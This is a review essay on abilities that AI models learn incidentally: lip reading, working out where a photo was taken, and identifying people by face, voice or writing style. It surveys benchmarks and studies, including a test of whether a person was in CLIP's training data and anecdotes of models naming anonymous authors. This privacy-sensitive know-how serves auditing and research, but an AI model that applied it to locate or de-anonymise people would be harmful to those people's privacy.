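Only a little lip-reading ability arose from ordinary video, according to *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026). Jain and Harte tested lip readers on silent clips of 2,189 single English words, without the context of a sentence to help. Volunteers had got about 17% of these words right, and the best model, a version of Auto-AVSR, got about 35%.

Jain and Harte also built a program that used no video of the lips, only the first few phonemes of each word, and chose the most likely word that began with them. It got 11% of the words right with two phonemes and 41% with three, which was more than the volunteers or the best lip reader got. On words from LRS3, whose training transcripts it had learned from, it got 77% right with three phonemes.

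This comparison is less damning than it looks, because the program received the correct phonemes, which often can't be read from the lips. Also, a word like "cat" has only three phonemes in total. Still, the comparison shows that a lip reader that catches the beginning of a word can often guess the rest.

Jain and Harte also found that the models made fewer errors on words that were more common in training. Across the models, the correlation between a word's error rate and its training frequency averaged 0.35 in size, compared with only 0.22 for the correlation between error rate and how hard the word was for people to lip-read. They conclude that the models rely mainly on memorised patterns of language. That may be right, but training includes more examples of people saying common words, so frequency could also help a model learn what those words look like on the lips.

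Some of the mistakes do seem to come from predicting likely words rather than reading lips. When a speaker said "gondola", a system called VSP-LLM, which attaches a large language model to AV-HuBERT, produced "you are not alone". In Yeo and colleagues' tests, the language model helped with talks like those in the training data but hardly at all with other video. On LRS3, VSP-LLM had a word error rate of 25.4%, against 28.6% for AV-HuBERT alone, while on WildVSR the rates were nearly equal, at 51.6% and 51.7%.

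If lip reading depends so much on knowledge of language, general models should have an advantage, because they model language far better than AV-HuBERT does.

### Can general models read lips?

The most direct evidence is a small, informal trial from October 2025, in which Google's general model Gemini 2.5 Pro got none of three clips right (Ogasawara, 2025, *Lip Reading with LLMs?*). A model that could read a third of such clips would still fail all three about 30% of the time, so the trial rules out only a fairly reliable lip reader. Google has since released several newer versions of Gemini.

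*OMNILINGUAL-MSASR* (Ge, Zhang et al., 2026) tested some of those newer models in October 2026, along with models from other companies. The models had to transcribe 297 recordings of several people talking, in six languages, and mark who spoke when. They received each recording both as sound alone and as video with sound.

Adding video did not consistently help. With video, Gemini 3.7 Flash made fewer errors in words and speakers, but its timing got worse. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite transcribed about equally well either way and timed the speech much better with video. Ge and colleagues also found that models missed less of the speech with video but confused the speakers slightly more often.

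This is an indirect test of lip reading. The sound stayed on throughout and the models were prompted to listen to it, so even a model that could read lips had little need to. The results suggest that some models can use the picture to notice that someone is speaking, which is much easier than working out the words.

A November 2026 test by Razlighi and colleagues comes closer. They used LTX-2.5, a general model that generates video and sound together. *LTX-2* (2026), which describes the model family, reports that these models produce natural speech in sync with the picture, so they must have learned something about how mouth movements relate to speech. Razlighi and colleagues trained LTX-2.5 further on less than 12 hours of speech to repair damaged soundtracks using the video.

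When babble drowned out the whole clip, the model on its own had a word error rate above 100%, which is worse than producing no speech at all. The babble may have misled it. The full system, which added a specialised lip reader, a language model and the option of ignoring the noisy sound, had an error rate of 49.8%. In another test, Razlighi and colleagues gave the model the right transcript but a video with the wrong lips, and its speech became significantly worse. The model seems to have learned enough about lips to match speech to them, but not enough to work out the speech from them.

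On this thin evidence, an auditor who predicted lip reading from the hours of talking faces in a general model's training data would probably have raised a false alarm. What the auditor should have predicted instead depends on why the prediction failed.

### Why might the skill be missing?

A model may receive too few frames to learn lip reading. The lip-reading systems that Jain and Harte tested take 25 frames a second. At 150 words a minute, a person says two or three words every second, so a model that took one frame a second would get one mouth shape for every two or three words. It couldn't learn to read lips at that rate, however much footage it was trained on. ImageBind also received too few frames. Frame rate is a less convincing explanation for LTX-2.5, because a model that generates speech in sync with a moving mouth has to represent fast movements somehow.

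Low resolution could also explain poor lip reading when the speaker is far away, but it does not take many pixels to read lips in close-ups. Zhang and colleagues shrank the whole face to 96 by 96 pixels, which, judging by the proportions of their images, left the area around the mouth only about 41 pixels wide. Their lip reader still did better than the one with a full-size crop of the mouth.

A model can also get the words more easily from sound, and when the speech is clear, the lips add very little information. *AVSRBench* reports that on LRS3, the specialised model Llama-AVSR had a word error rate of 0.74% from sound alone and 0.79% from sound and video together. A model that trains mostly on clear speech therefore has almost nothing to gain from looking at the mouth. This fits Shi and colleagues' experience and probably explains a good deal of it.

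However, general models do not always favour sound. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside such models when the sound and the picture conflict. The models' answers mostly matched the picture, although their middle layers still contained useful information about the sound. The researchers traced this to training. The models behaved much like the image-and-text models they were built on, which suggests that they had learned little from sound. Even if raw video contains many examples of lips paired with sound, the pairing may have hardly any effect on training such a model.

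Their finding also raises the question of elicitation, which means finding the prompt, tool or extra training that brings out a skill a model already has. A model can hold information that doesn't appear in its answers. After its unlabelled training, AV-HuBERT could not write a single word, but further training on 30 hours of transcribed clips made it one of the best lip readers of its time. Testing Gemini with three clips and a prompt doesn't show what it could do after similar training. Razlighi and colleagues did give LTX-2.5 extra training, but they were teaching it to repair speech, with a lip reader available to supply the words.

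Shi and colleagues published AV-HuBERT's code and trained models, so a general model that can run software could gain lip reading even more simply by using AV-HuBERT as a tool, whatever was in its own training data.

An experiment could separate most of these explanations. Researchers could test one general model on silent close-ups at one frame a second and then at 25, and repeat both tests after training it on 30 hours of transcribed clips. If the model could read lips with only the extra frames, it had already learned the skill, and the usual way of feeding it video had hidden this. If it also needed the transcribed clips, researchers could train a similar model that had never seen talking faces on the same 30 hours. The difference between the two models would measure how much the first had learned from the incidental pairing.

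## How did models learn to tell where a photo was taken?

OpenAI built CLIP as a general model of images and text, but it also learned geolocation, which means working out where a photograph was taken. Lip reading, by contrast, appeared mainly where researchers set out to teach it. Radford and colleagues noticed during CLIP's development that it could recognise "many places and locations", and then built a test to measure how well.

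### Which pairings teach location?

Captions are the most obvious source of location information, since more than 40% of those that Basu and colleagues sampled named a place. Many captions in web datasets are alt text, the description a web page stores for people who cannot see the image. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) counts country names in the alt text of one such dataset, and the counts are skewed heavily towards industrialised and English-speaking countries. Place names are hard to count because a word like "Buffalo" may mean a city or an animal. On captions with place names from around the world, Basu and colleagues found that a simple look-up in a list of places got only 24% of its country guesses right, while a language model that could consult the same list got 97% right.

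Models can also learn about location from text that has no photograph beside it. Players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing where Google Street View scenes are, share tips on how road markings and bollards look in different countries. A model trained on those tips and on captioned pictures of bollards can link a bollard in a photo to a country. *Where on Earth?* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collected 503 public videos in which somebody works out a location step by step. These videos are close to being lessons for a model, although they were made to teach people.

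Some images are paired with exact coordinates, such as the geotags in phone photos and the locations recorded for each picture in street-level collections like Street View and Mapillary. A model like CLIP receives only pixels and text, so it learns nothing from a geotag unless somebody converts it to text.

A sign in a photograph can act as a location label, because it pairs a language or a town's name with the scenery around it. *GeoCloak* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a picture that can be placed in Cambodia by a small floor sign in Khmer script. Radford and colleagues noticed early on that CLIP was learning to read, so it could make some use of such signs.

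### What CLIP could do

Radford and colleagues built a test called Country211 from geotagged Flickr photos. It has 100 test photos for each of 211 countries and territories, so a random guess is right about 0.5% of the time. In a zero-shot evaluation, a large version of CLIP named the right country for 32.7% of the photos.

Training a simple classifier on CLIP's internal numbers, with about 200 labelled photos per country, raised accuracy to 42.9%. The same procedure reached only about 18% with a network of similar design that had learned from labelled objects. The two networks differed in more than their labels, but CLIP had evidently learned a good deal about places that the other had not.

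The team also tested CLIP on IM2GPS. CLIP cannot produce coordinates, so they used it to match each test photo to the most similar of a million reference photos, then copied that photo's location. This put 13.9% of the test photos within 1 km of the right spot, 32.9% within 25 km (roughly the right city) and 62.0% within 750 km (roughly the right country). One of the best specialised systems of the time scored 16.9%, 43.0% and 66.7%. This was not zero-shot use, because the reference photos supplied the coordinates.

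A further experiment trained the same small network on two datasets of equal size, one of Flickr photos with their text and one drawn from CLIP's own web data. On Country211 zero-shot, the network scored 5.2% after training on Flickr and 5.3% after training on CLIP's data. With the labelled photos added, the scores rose to 23.1% and 17.3%. The Flickr-trained network may have learned more about how places look without learning their names. But Country211 came from the same Flickr collection, so its advantage may instead have come from training on pictures by the same photographers.

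Radford and colleagues included a section on surveillance because of its importance to society. In it, they tested whether CLIP could name celebrities and interpret stills from security cameras, but they did not test geolocation. CLIP chose the right description of a still 91.8% of the time, but only 51.1% when the options included a nearly correct one, and it was close to chance at spotting small details. They thought CLIP had little appeal for common surveillance tasks, which specialised systems already did well, but could make niche tasks possible where no training data existed. The IM2GPS geolocation results are in an appendix that does not discuss privacy.

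### How much did deliberate training add?

Specialised systems learn from photos that people have deliberately matched with locations. Some divide the Earth into cells and learn to pick the right one. *GeoCLIP* (2023) describes a system that uses CLIP's image network to match pictures to coordinates instead of captions. On Im2GPS3k, a set of about 3,000 Flickr photos, it placed 14.1% within 1 km of their true location and 69.7% within 750 km. On GWS15k, a geographically balanced test, the figures were 0.6% and 45.7%.

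A better way to measure how much of this ability is incidental is to train CLIP deliberately on the task and see how much it improves. *Learning Generalized Zero-Shot Learners for Open-Domain Image Geolocalization* (2023) does this with Street View images and automatically written captions. The resulting model, StreetCLIP, beat plain CLIP by only 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on how close a guess had to be. On Im2GPS3k it also beat the previous record for guesses within 750 km by 2.4 points, so plain CLIP was already within about a point of that record.

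At the scale of countries, CLIP could locate photos nearly as well after training on ordinary web data as the best specialised systems of the time. The comparison may understate what deliberate training can do, because StreetCLIP was trained on street views, while the test photos were holiday snaps and similar pictures. Specialised systems were also still more accurate at shorter distances.

### How well do general models do now?

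*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares 25 general models that take images and answer in text. OpenAI's o3 came first, naming the right country for 77.5% of photos and the right city for 41.3%, averaged over several datasets.

In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) compared models with three of the world's best GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion, on Street View scenes from 500 locations. The players named the right country 97.3%, 96.7% and 90.0% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.2%, Gemini 3 Pro 90.4% and GPT-5 88.4%, while four small models with downloadable weights scored between 58% and 69%. Talreja and colleagues conclude that people are still slightly ahead. However, the best models they tested are no longer the newest.

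Scores depend heavily on the choice of photos. Qian and colleagues removed easy pictures, such as those with a national flag, from their EarthWhere benchmark. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 68.4% on its country test, although it had just four neighbouring or culturally similar countries to choose from.

Identifying the street where a photo was taken can endanger someone, though identifying the country rarely does. Wu and colleagues excluded photos dominated by a famous landmark, because people who post those probably want others to know where they are. Gemini 3.1 Pro still named the city for 51.3% of the remaining photos. In *VeilLens*, Jin, Li and Sun (2026) found that a preview version of the same model placed 40.2% of photos within half a kilometre of where they were taken. That fell to 14.6% when they edited out the visible clues.

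### Knowledge, reasoning and search

A model may recognise a place at once, work it out from clues, or look it up. To identify countries, models seem to rely mostly on recognition. In Qian and colleagues' country test, letting models search the web lowered accuracy by 1.7% on average, and more reasoning made little difference.

Talreja and colleagues scored models' explanations for their location guesses from 0 to 100, based on how well each matched an expert's. Experts' explanations averaged 57 when compared with one another, and the best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. Small open models scored 22 to 29, not much better than the 18 scored by a language model that was given the location but not the photo. Models tended to give the answer first and then justify it, sometimes with details that were not in the photo. Models can evidently locate a photo without being able to identify the evidence,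 so an auditor can't rely on a model's own account of how it reached its answer.

Reasoning and search help more with streets. EarthWhere has a second set of 310 images with richer clues, taken from the step-by-step videos. When the answer was a place name, web access raised scores by about 6.5% in relative terms. Raising reasoning effort from low to medium also helped, but raising it further to high did not. When Qian and colleagues gave some models up to three of the clues in words, scores generally rose, apparently because the models could interpret the clues but had failed to detect them in the images.

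Zooming in can recover some of those details. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that zooms in on promising parts of a photo, runs a reverse image search on the crops, and reads the captions of the pages it finds. It was about 3 to 5% more accurate than o3 on its own, and up to 8% more accurate than GPT-4o on difficult images. Some of the gain came from answering more often, since "unknown" counted as wrong and the agent gave that answer less than half as often.

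CLIP learned to locate photos from examples that paired photos with place names. An agent using reverse image search can find the same pairings on the web when it guesses a location, even if the captions were removed from the training data.

### Did anybody intend it?

CLIP's developers probably did not intend it to learn this skill, but that is much less certain for its successors. Country211 has become a common test for models like CLIP. Wu and colleagues list several projects that trained vision-language models for geolocation, some by rewarding them for good guesses. Google and OpenAI do not publish their full training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Gemini's or GPT-5's skill is incidental.

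Some models also withhold locations they may be able to identify. In the 2025 comparison of 25 models, Google's Gemma models consistently gave no direct location, possibly because of a restriction. Yet a Gemma model named the right country for 64.0% of the scenes in GeoRC. When Zhang and colleagues put a visible watermark on photos saying that geolocation was not allowed, both the ordinary models and the team's own agent declined to guess. Such restrictions change what a model will answer but don't remove what it has learned, and Wu and colleagues point out that an attacker can switch to a model without them.

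### Where, or who?

Any test of geolocation has to keep the answers out of the training data. *X Marks the Spot* (2026) describes how they can leak in through Flickr test photos, which were often taken near training photos. A system can then score well by copying a nearby training photo's coordinates. The makers of OpenStreetView-5M (OSV-5M), a large street-level benchmark, therefore kept test photos at least 1 km from training photos.

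Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Where or Who?* that separating training and test photos by distance does not stop information from leaking between them. One person's photos tend to share a camera, certain habits and a region. If a photographer has pictures in both sets, a system can match a test photo to that person's training photos and give the same region without recognising the place.

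Four of five benchmarks had test photos from photographers who also appeared in the training data, counting each uploading account as one photographer. In OSV-5M, these photographers took 98.2% of the test photos, and 86.9% of those taken at least 100 km from any training photo. In three other benchmarks, the share was between 56.0% and 75.3%. Im2GPS3k had no overlap, but just 198 photographers took all of its photos.

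To measure the effect, Jiang and colleagues re-divided OSV-5M so that no photographer appeared in both the training and test sets. This left about 18% fewer training photos, which could have lowered scores by itself, so they made a control set of the same size by dropping photos at random. They retrained the specialised systems on each set, or gave them each set to search, and tested every system on the same photos. The table shows how often six of the 11 systems named the right country on a sample of 5,000 photos.

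| System | Original data | Random control | Photographers separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLONK (generates likely locations) | 73.6% | 73.7% | 46.9% |
| GeoRanker (searches, then ranks candidates) | 70.8% | 70.1% | 47.8% |
| Copying the most similar photo's location | 70.7% | 70.4% | 42.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66.4% | not applicable | 66.4% |
| QuadTree (picks a cell on the map) | 60.4% | 58.8% | 20.2% |
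| GPT-6.1 Sol | 57.9% | not applicable | 57.9% |

The smaller dataset made almost no difference, but separating photographers lowered the specialised systems' scores by 22 to 39 points. Gemini rose from fourth place to first and GPT-6.1 Sol from sixth to second. The new split also left some regions without training photos, but that explains little of the drop. PLONK's score fell by 24.8 points on test photos from map cells that still had training photos, compared with 26.6 points on the full test set.

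The same happened on YFCC4k, a Flickr benchmark. GeoRanker placed 25.1% of photos within 1 km of their true location with the control data, and 12.1% without the test photographers' pictures. It had scored 32.7% with the original data, helped by 467 test photos that were also in the collection it searched.

Jiang and colleagues then checked which photos the simple copying method had matched. On OSV-5M, the best match came from the test photo's own photographer 57.9% of the time, while the expected rate was 32.3% if the method had ignored who took the pictures. When they replaced those matches with the best match from another photographer, accuracy on the affected photos fell from 93.1% to 48.3%. For 71% of those photos, other photographers had pictures taken within 50 km, but the method's new choice was that close only 2.9% of the time.

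When two candidate photos were about equally far from the right spot and a separate image model rated them as equally similar to the test photo, the method still favoured the one by the same photographer. This suggests that the preference was not only due to photos by the same person looking more alike. Expert GeoGuessr players also use clues about how a photo was taken. The clues they gave Talreja and colleagues included the Street View car and the quality of its camera.

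The general models' scores did not change, but separating the photographers could not have affected them because Jiang and colleagues could not retrain Gemini or GPT-6.1 Sol. These models may also benefit from the leak if their own training data included other pictures by the same photographers.

A data auditor can't assume that a system will learn what a pairing's label suggests. OSV-5M's nearly five million photos pair coordinates with the appearance of places, but also with the marks of particular cameras and people. A system may learn those marks instead, as the iris programs did with mascara. An auditor who counted only geotagged photos would therefore overestimate how well a system could place a stranger's picture, and counting photographers as well would help correct this.

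That auditor would also miss the ability to match photos by photographer. One of the systems had learned its image features only from Flickr, yet on OSV-5M, where all the photographers were new to it, it still favoured pictures by the same photographer. Somebody might use a model with this ability to connect an anonymous account with a named one. That would be a sensitive capability in its own right, but Jiang and colleagues measured only the effect on geolocation.

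### Does accuracy follow the captions?

If models learn location from captions, they should do better on regions with more captions. Basu and colleagues found that a country's share of English captions correlates strongly with the size of its economy (0.82).

Accuracy loosely follows a similar pattern. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *VLMs as GeoGuessr Masters*, tested four models from 2024 on 1,200 Street View images from 111 cities. On average, the models named the right country for 85.4% of images from the United States, 79.4% from India, 70.2% from Brazil, 58.8% from Russia and 56.9% from Nigeria. Brazil's score is hard to explain by English captions alone. Of those that name a place, only 1.8% name one in South America, compared with 3.8% for Africa. Captions in other languages may help explain the score. South America accounts for 26.4% of the Spanish ones, though Brazilians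 mostly write in Portuguese.

The gap between countries also depends on the model. Llama 3.2 named the right country for 95.3% of the American images and 38.3% of the Nigerian ones, while GPT-4o got 97.3% and 81.3%. So a shortage of captions seems to reduce accuracy less in a stronger model, and an auditor would need to know something about the model as well as the captions to predict regional accuracy.

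Within countries, the models guessed big cities too often. GPT-4o answered "Lagos" for 43.7% of the Nigerian images, although only 10% were taken there. Huang and colleagues treat this as a bias. We would also expect it from a model that recognises Nigeria but not the city, because the likeliest answer would be the city that captions mention most.

EarthWhere shows a much larger regional gap. With web access, Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 65.6% of the images from YouTube videos within 1 km of their true location, but only 6.4% of those from the Chinese site Bilibili. Qian and colleagues attribute such gaps to regional bias, since the YouTube images are mostly from Europe and America and the Bilibili images are mostly from China. But the two sets may also differ in difficulty, and the videos reveal the locations, so a model could have learned some of them in training.

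All of these comparisons set one group's captions against another group's test scores. The most direct test is an ablation in *No Filter* (2024), which compares CLIP-like models trained on image-text pairs from around the world with models trained only on the English pairs. The English-only models did better on standard benchmarks but worse at telling where pictures came from after seeing a few labelled examples. This supports the idea that the mix of captions affects the skill, although removing whole languages changes much besides the number of pictures from each region. A developer who keeps only English captions to improve benchmark scores may therefore unintentionally weaken a model's geolocation.

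## How did models learn to recognise people by face, voice and writing?

Web pages often name the person whose face, voice or writing they contain. A caption names the people in a photograph, a podcast host introduces a guest, and an article carries a byline. People give these names to credit someone or to tell the audience who is who, but each name also creates an incidental pairing with a face, a voice or a writing style. A model that learns enough of these pairings can use a photograph, a recording or a piece of text to identify someone its user doesn't know.

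People are harder to learn than countries because there are so many of them. A large web dataset may mention almost every country thousands of times but many people only once or twice. If the quantization model is right that learning a rare skill takes a minimum number of examples, an AI model should recognise people who appear often but not the rest. An auditor would then need to know that minimum.

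### Faces

As part of their work on surveillance, Radford and colleagues tested whether CLIP could name celebrities. They gave it about 8,000 photographs and a list of possible names for each one. The best version of CLIP picked the right name from a list of 100 59.2% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Accuracy fell to 43.3% with 1,000 names, but only to 42.2% with 2,000. So CLIP seems to have linked face and name fairly firmly for some celebrities, and weakly or not at all for others.

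Commercial services such as Google's did better than CLIP. Radford and colleagues still thought the result noteworthy, because CLIP had learned the names only from its pretraining data, without a dataset of labelled faces. They also forecast that more powerful models would need fewer photographs of a person to connect the face with the name.

Celebrities have thousands of captioned photos online, so this test could not show how few a model needs to recognise someone. Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2022) measured that in *Does CLIP Know My Face?* with their identity inference attack, which tests whether a model's training data included captioned photos of a particular person. The tester needs the person's name, some photos of them and the ability to query the model.

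The tester puts the real name into a list of 1,000, in which the other names are random combinations of common American first names and surnames. CLIP then picks the best match for each photo, using a stock caption such as "a photo of X" with each name in place of X. The name that it picks for the most photos is its answer for that caption. The tester repeats this with 21 stock captions in all. If $z_i$ is the answer for caption $i$ and $z$ is the real name, the score is

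$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{21}\mathbb{1}[z_i=z]$$

where each term is 1 if the names match and 0 if they do not. If $S$ is at least 1, the tester concludes that the person was in the training data. One correct answer can be enough because a lucky one is so unlikely. A model that had never come across the person would have to choose the same name out of 1,000 for photo after photo.

To check the test, Hintersdorf and colleagues built a dataset whose contents they controlled. They started from Conceptual Captions, whose makers had replaced people's names with general words, and added named photos of 100 actors. They left out another 100 actors for comparison. They trained 18 models, using three network designs and between 1 and 75 photos of each actor. They also ran the test on existing models trained on LAION-400M, a web dataset of 400 million image-text pairs, and counted how many of its captions contained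 each person's name.

| Training data | Named photos of each person | People the test detected |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions (2.8 million pairs) | 1 | 24.9% |
| Conceptual Captions | 10 | about two in three |
| Conceptual Captions | 75 | more than 95% |
| LAION-400M | 25 to 50 | about three in five |

The test wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the actors whom the team had left out. For LAION-400M, it wrongly flagged no one, but that result covers only eight people because the team struggled to find celebrities missing from the dataset. All 507 actors they first looked up were in it.

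These results suggest that the number of photos matters more than their share of the dataset. An actor with 10 photos in Conceptual Captions accounts for one pair in 280,000. Someone with 25 to 50 photos in LAION-400M accounts for only one in 8 to 16 million, yet the test detected such people nearly as often. The quantization model would predict this, although the two groups of models also differed in size and training.

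The figure for a single photo may not apply to models trained differently, because these networks went through Conceptual Captions 50 times. A model that sees a photo only once might learn much less from it. Detecting whether someone was in the training data is also easier than naming them. The tester already has the right name and up to 30 photos, and needs only one success among 21 captions. Somebody with one snapshot of a stranger would have none of these advantages, and Hintersdorf and colleagues left that case to future research. For ethical reasons, they tested only public figures, whose photos tend to be clear and well lit.

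Their evidence on Radford and colleagues' forecast is mixed. Among the LAION-400M models, the largest had a detection rate 11.75 percentage points higher than the smallest. In the controlled experiment, network size made no noticeable difference.

### Voices

Recognising a voice can mean naming the speaker, telling whether two recordings have the same speaker, or inferring traits such as age. A model learns these skills from different pairings in its training data. To name speakers, it needs voices paired with names. To match recordings, it needs several recordings of each person, but not their names. It can learn to infer traits from recordings paired with facts about the speaker, such as a lecture posted with the lecturer's biography.

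OpenAI treated identifying people by voice as a privacy risk when it released GPT-4o, a model that takes speech directly as input. In the GPT-4o system card (2024), a report on the model's risks and safety tests, OpenAI said it had trained the model to refuse requests to do this. GPT-4o could still answer if the words themselves identified the speaker, as a famous quotation might. OpenAI tested whether the model refused when it should, so the test did not measure how many voices GPT-4o could have named.

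Researchers have published more about traits. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HearSay Benchmark*, tested 13 models on 22,064 audio clips, mostly from public lectures. They took the correct answers from speakers' biographies and other records, and people checked the answers drawn from biographies. The table shows the average accuracy of the nine models they class as open-source and the best result among all 13.

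| Trait | Average of nine open models | Best of all 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| Health | 42.9% | 49.6% |
| Age | 30.5% | 50.3% |
| Social stratum | 26.6% | 47.2% |
| Accent | 25.9% | 54.1% |
| Income | 25.9% | 61.2% |
| Weight | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| Education | 14.5% | 58.3% |

Only the gender result is strong across most of the models, and most people could do as well by ear. The models may not have learned this from incidental pairings, because many speech datasets label the speaker's gender and some developers may have trained their models on these curated pairs.

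The results for education and income come mainly from one model, Qwen3-Omni-Flash, which got only 8.0% on social stratum. It is hard to explain why a model that can infer income from a voice so well would do so badly on social position.

Wang and colleagues attribute the results to the sound of the voice rather than the words, because the models did far worse with only transcripts. But their transcript scores were below chance, which suggests that the models often gave no usable answer. If so, the comparison can't show how much the words reveal.

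Refusals also complicate the scores. GPT-4o's audio version refused every question about weight and 63% of those about gender, and it got 4.3% of the gender questions right. A model that could not recognise gender would have scored higher by guessing, so that score reflects GPT-4o's refusals. The open models rarely refused questions about gender, age or accent.

The newest evidence on matching recordings concerns networks that nobody designed to recognise people. A smart speaker that listens for breaking glass or coughing may turn each sound into an embedding, a list of numbers that a network computes from it, and send that to a server instead of the recording. *What Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (Chhaglani, 2027), a conference paper that appeared in November 2026, examined whether such embeddings reveal who was speaking.

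Chhaglani put 100 two-second clips from Common Voice, a public collection of speech, through four widely used networks. A simple classifier then received the embedding of one clip from each of five speakers and had to identify the speaker of other clips. Its accuracy ranged from 43% with a network called YAMNet to 72% with one called CLAP. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

The result shows that the embeddings retain some information about identity, but with only five speakers it gives little indication of how much. Picking one speaker out of five takes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits of information, while picking one out of a million takes about 20. The classifier may also have used differences in recording conditions, because Common Voice volunteers record themselves at home and each speaker's clips may share a microphone and a room. Chhaglani describes the study as an initial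 audit and plans a larger one.

CLAP revealed the most about both identity and gender. It learned by matching sounds with written descriptions, as CLIP did with images. This training could explain the result, but the networks differ in many other ways, and Chhaglani notes that only controlled experiments could separate the causes.

None of these experiments shows a general model naming people from their voices. Podcasts and interviews certainly pair voices with names, and OpenAI evidently thought the skill plausible enough to train against it. How well current models could do it is still unknown.

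### From a photo to a voice

In February 2026 the Chinese company ByteDance opened a new video generator, Seedance 2.0, for testing. Pan Tianhong, a popular presenter who founded the tech outlet MediaStorm, uploaded a photo of Pan's own face. According to TechNode, the model produced speech nearly identical to Pan's real voice without a recording. Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool* reports that Seedance also recreated Pan's office and showed the presenter from behind. Pan called the results "terrifying".

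Within days, ByteDance stopped accepting photos and videos of real people as references in Jimeng, the app that offered Seedance. Users who want an avatar of themselves now have to record their face and voice first.

Seedance may have memorised Pan, whose videos pair the same face with the same voice for hours. If Seedance had trained on them, a photo could have been enough for it to reproduce the voice, just as CLIP can match a photo of an actor to a name. Alternatively, Seedance may have learned a general link between faces and voices and would have produced a fitting voice for anyone.

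Faces and voices are linked in a general way, because a face shows much about a person's age and sex, and both affect the voice. *MuteSwap* (Liu, Fang and Lin, 2025) describes research that has used such links since 2021 to choose a voice for a speaker from photographs. The paper's system reads a person's lips in a silent video and produces the speech in a voice that suits someone else's face. It learns the link by contrastive training on faces and voices, and can then choose voices for people who were not in its training data.

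But choosing a suitable voice is much easier than reproducing a particular one. Suppose a photo reveals a person's sex and which of eight equally common age groups they belong to. That is 4 bits of information, which narrows a million voices down to about 60,000. Faces probably reveal somewhat more, and many of those voices would sound alike to a listener. Even so, a model using only the general link between faces and voices would usually produce a voice that only resembles the right one.

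Developers who want a particular person's voice usually ask for a sample. In *Identity as Presence*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a video generator from the Chinese company Tencent that takes both a photo and a voice recording of the person. To train it, they deliberately matched faces with voices across different clips of the same person and removed dubbed footage. They describe such matched data as scarce. Their use of a recording suggests that a face alone is not enough to determine a voice.

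The office also suggests memorisation. A model that had learned only a general link between faces and voices couldn't work out what somebody's workplace looks like, unless part of it was visible in the photo. Memorised footage would explain both the voice and the office. But the evidence is still one demonstration by one person, and neither report gives a measurement of how similar the voices were.

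A fairly simple experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would recruit people who have never appeared in public videos, give the model one photo of each, and have it generate speech. A speaker-recognition program would then try to match each generated voice to the person's real one among recordings of, say, 20 people of the same sex, age and accent. If Seedance had only memorised well-known people, the program would do no better than chance, or 5%. A score well above that would mean the model could infer individual features of a voice from a face. Repeating the test with presenters who have different amounts of footage online would show how much footage the model needs to memorise a voice.

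Outsiders can no longer run this test properly on the Jimeng app, because its verification step collects a recording of the user's voice. ByteDance could run it and also check whether Pan's videos were in the training data.

The two explanations put different people at risk. Memorisation would mostly endanger people with a lot of public footage, and an auditor could predict who they are by counting the hours of video of each person. A general link would affect anyone whose photograph is available, including people who have never posted a recording.

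### An unpublished draft

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.7, 125 words from an unpublished draft about a Ukrainian television series and asked who had written them, and the model named Piper. According to Piper's article in The Argument, *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, ChatGPT guessed the columnist Matthew Yglesias and Gemini guessed the blogger Scott Alexander. Piper had switched off the memory feature and used a private mode. A friend got the same result on another computer, and so did Piper through Anthropic's developer interface, so the model was probably not reading the name from account data.

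A draft about politics by a political journalist is a fairly easy case, so Piper tried other kinds of writing:

- For a progress report on a pupil's schoolwork, Claude named Piper, ChatGPT named the writer Freddie deBoer and Gemini named Duncan Sabien.
- For a film review, which Piper had never published, Claude and ChatGPT both named Piper, while Gemini guessed the novelist Ursula Vernon. A week earlier, the previous version of Claude had insisted on another critic.
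- For a fantasy novel, Claude needed about 500 words to name Piper. ChatGPT guessed the novelist K. J. Parker.
- For a college application essay from 15 years earlier, Claude and ChatGPT both named Piper.

The last essay was about competitive debating, which Piper had written about elsewhere, so the topic may have helped. The models often gave nonsensical reasons for their answers. Claude, for instance, justified its answer on the film review by saying that effective altruists famously love the film. As with geolocation, even when a model answered correctly, its explanation was not a reliable account of how it had reached the answer.

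Piper then tried passages by friends who had published little under their own names, and Claude failed to identify the writers. Given one friend's messages from a private chat group, it guessed Piper and another member of the group. Piper thinks friends pick up one another's writing habits. If so, a model could place an unknown writer in the right social circle because their style resembles that of members who do publish.

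A reader of The Argument suggested a more mundane explanation. Piper gives this puzzle to every new model, so the training data may link the request with Piper's name, and Claude may try that name early. This would explain the wrong guess about the friend. If so, Claude should also often name Piper as the author of text by strangers, which Piper did not check at scale.

Another reader failed to reproduce the result at first, because Claude kept suggesting writers whom the reader had listed in the app's settings. After the reader deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper. Other people tried the puzzle on their own writing, with mixed results. One blogger found that Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini all recognised three short unpublished passages but none of four college application drafts from 2003. Another writer had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came more from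 the topic than the style.

All of this evidence is informal. Writers who get a striking result are more likely to report it, and hardly anyone counted how often a model named the wrong person. But the evidence fits the idea that a model's ability to recognise a writer depends on how much signed text by that writer exists.

### From anecdotes to 15,000 reviews

In December 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues published a much larger study, *Frontier models need only one text*. They gave models one text at a time and asked for the author's name. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no other samples of the author's writing. To rule out memorisation, the team used 18,677 texts that had either never been public or had appeared only very recently.

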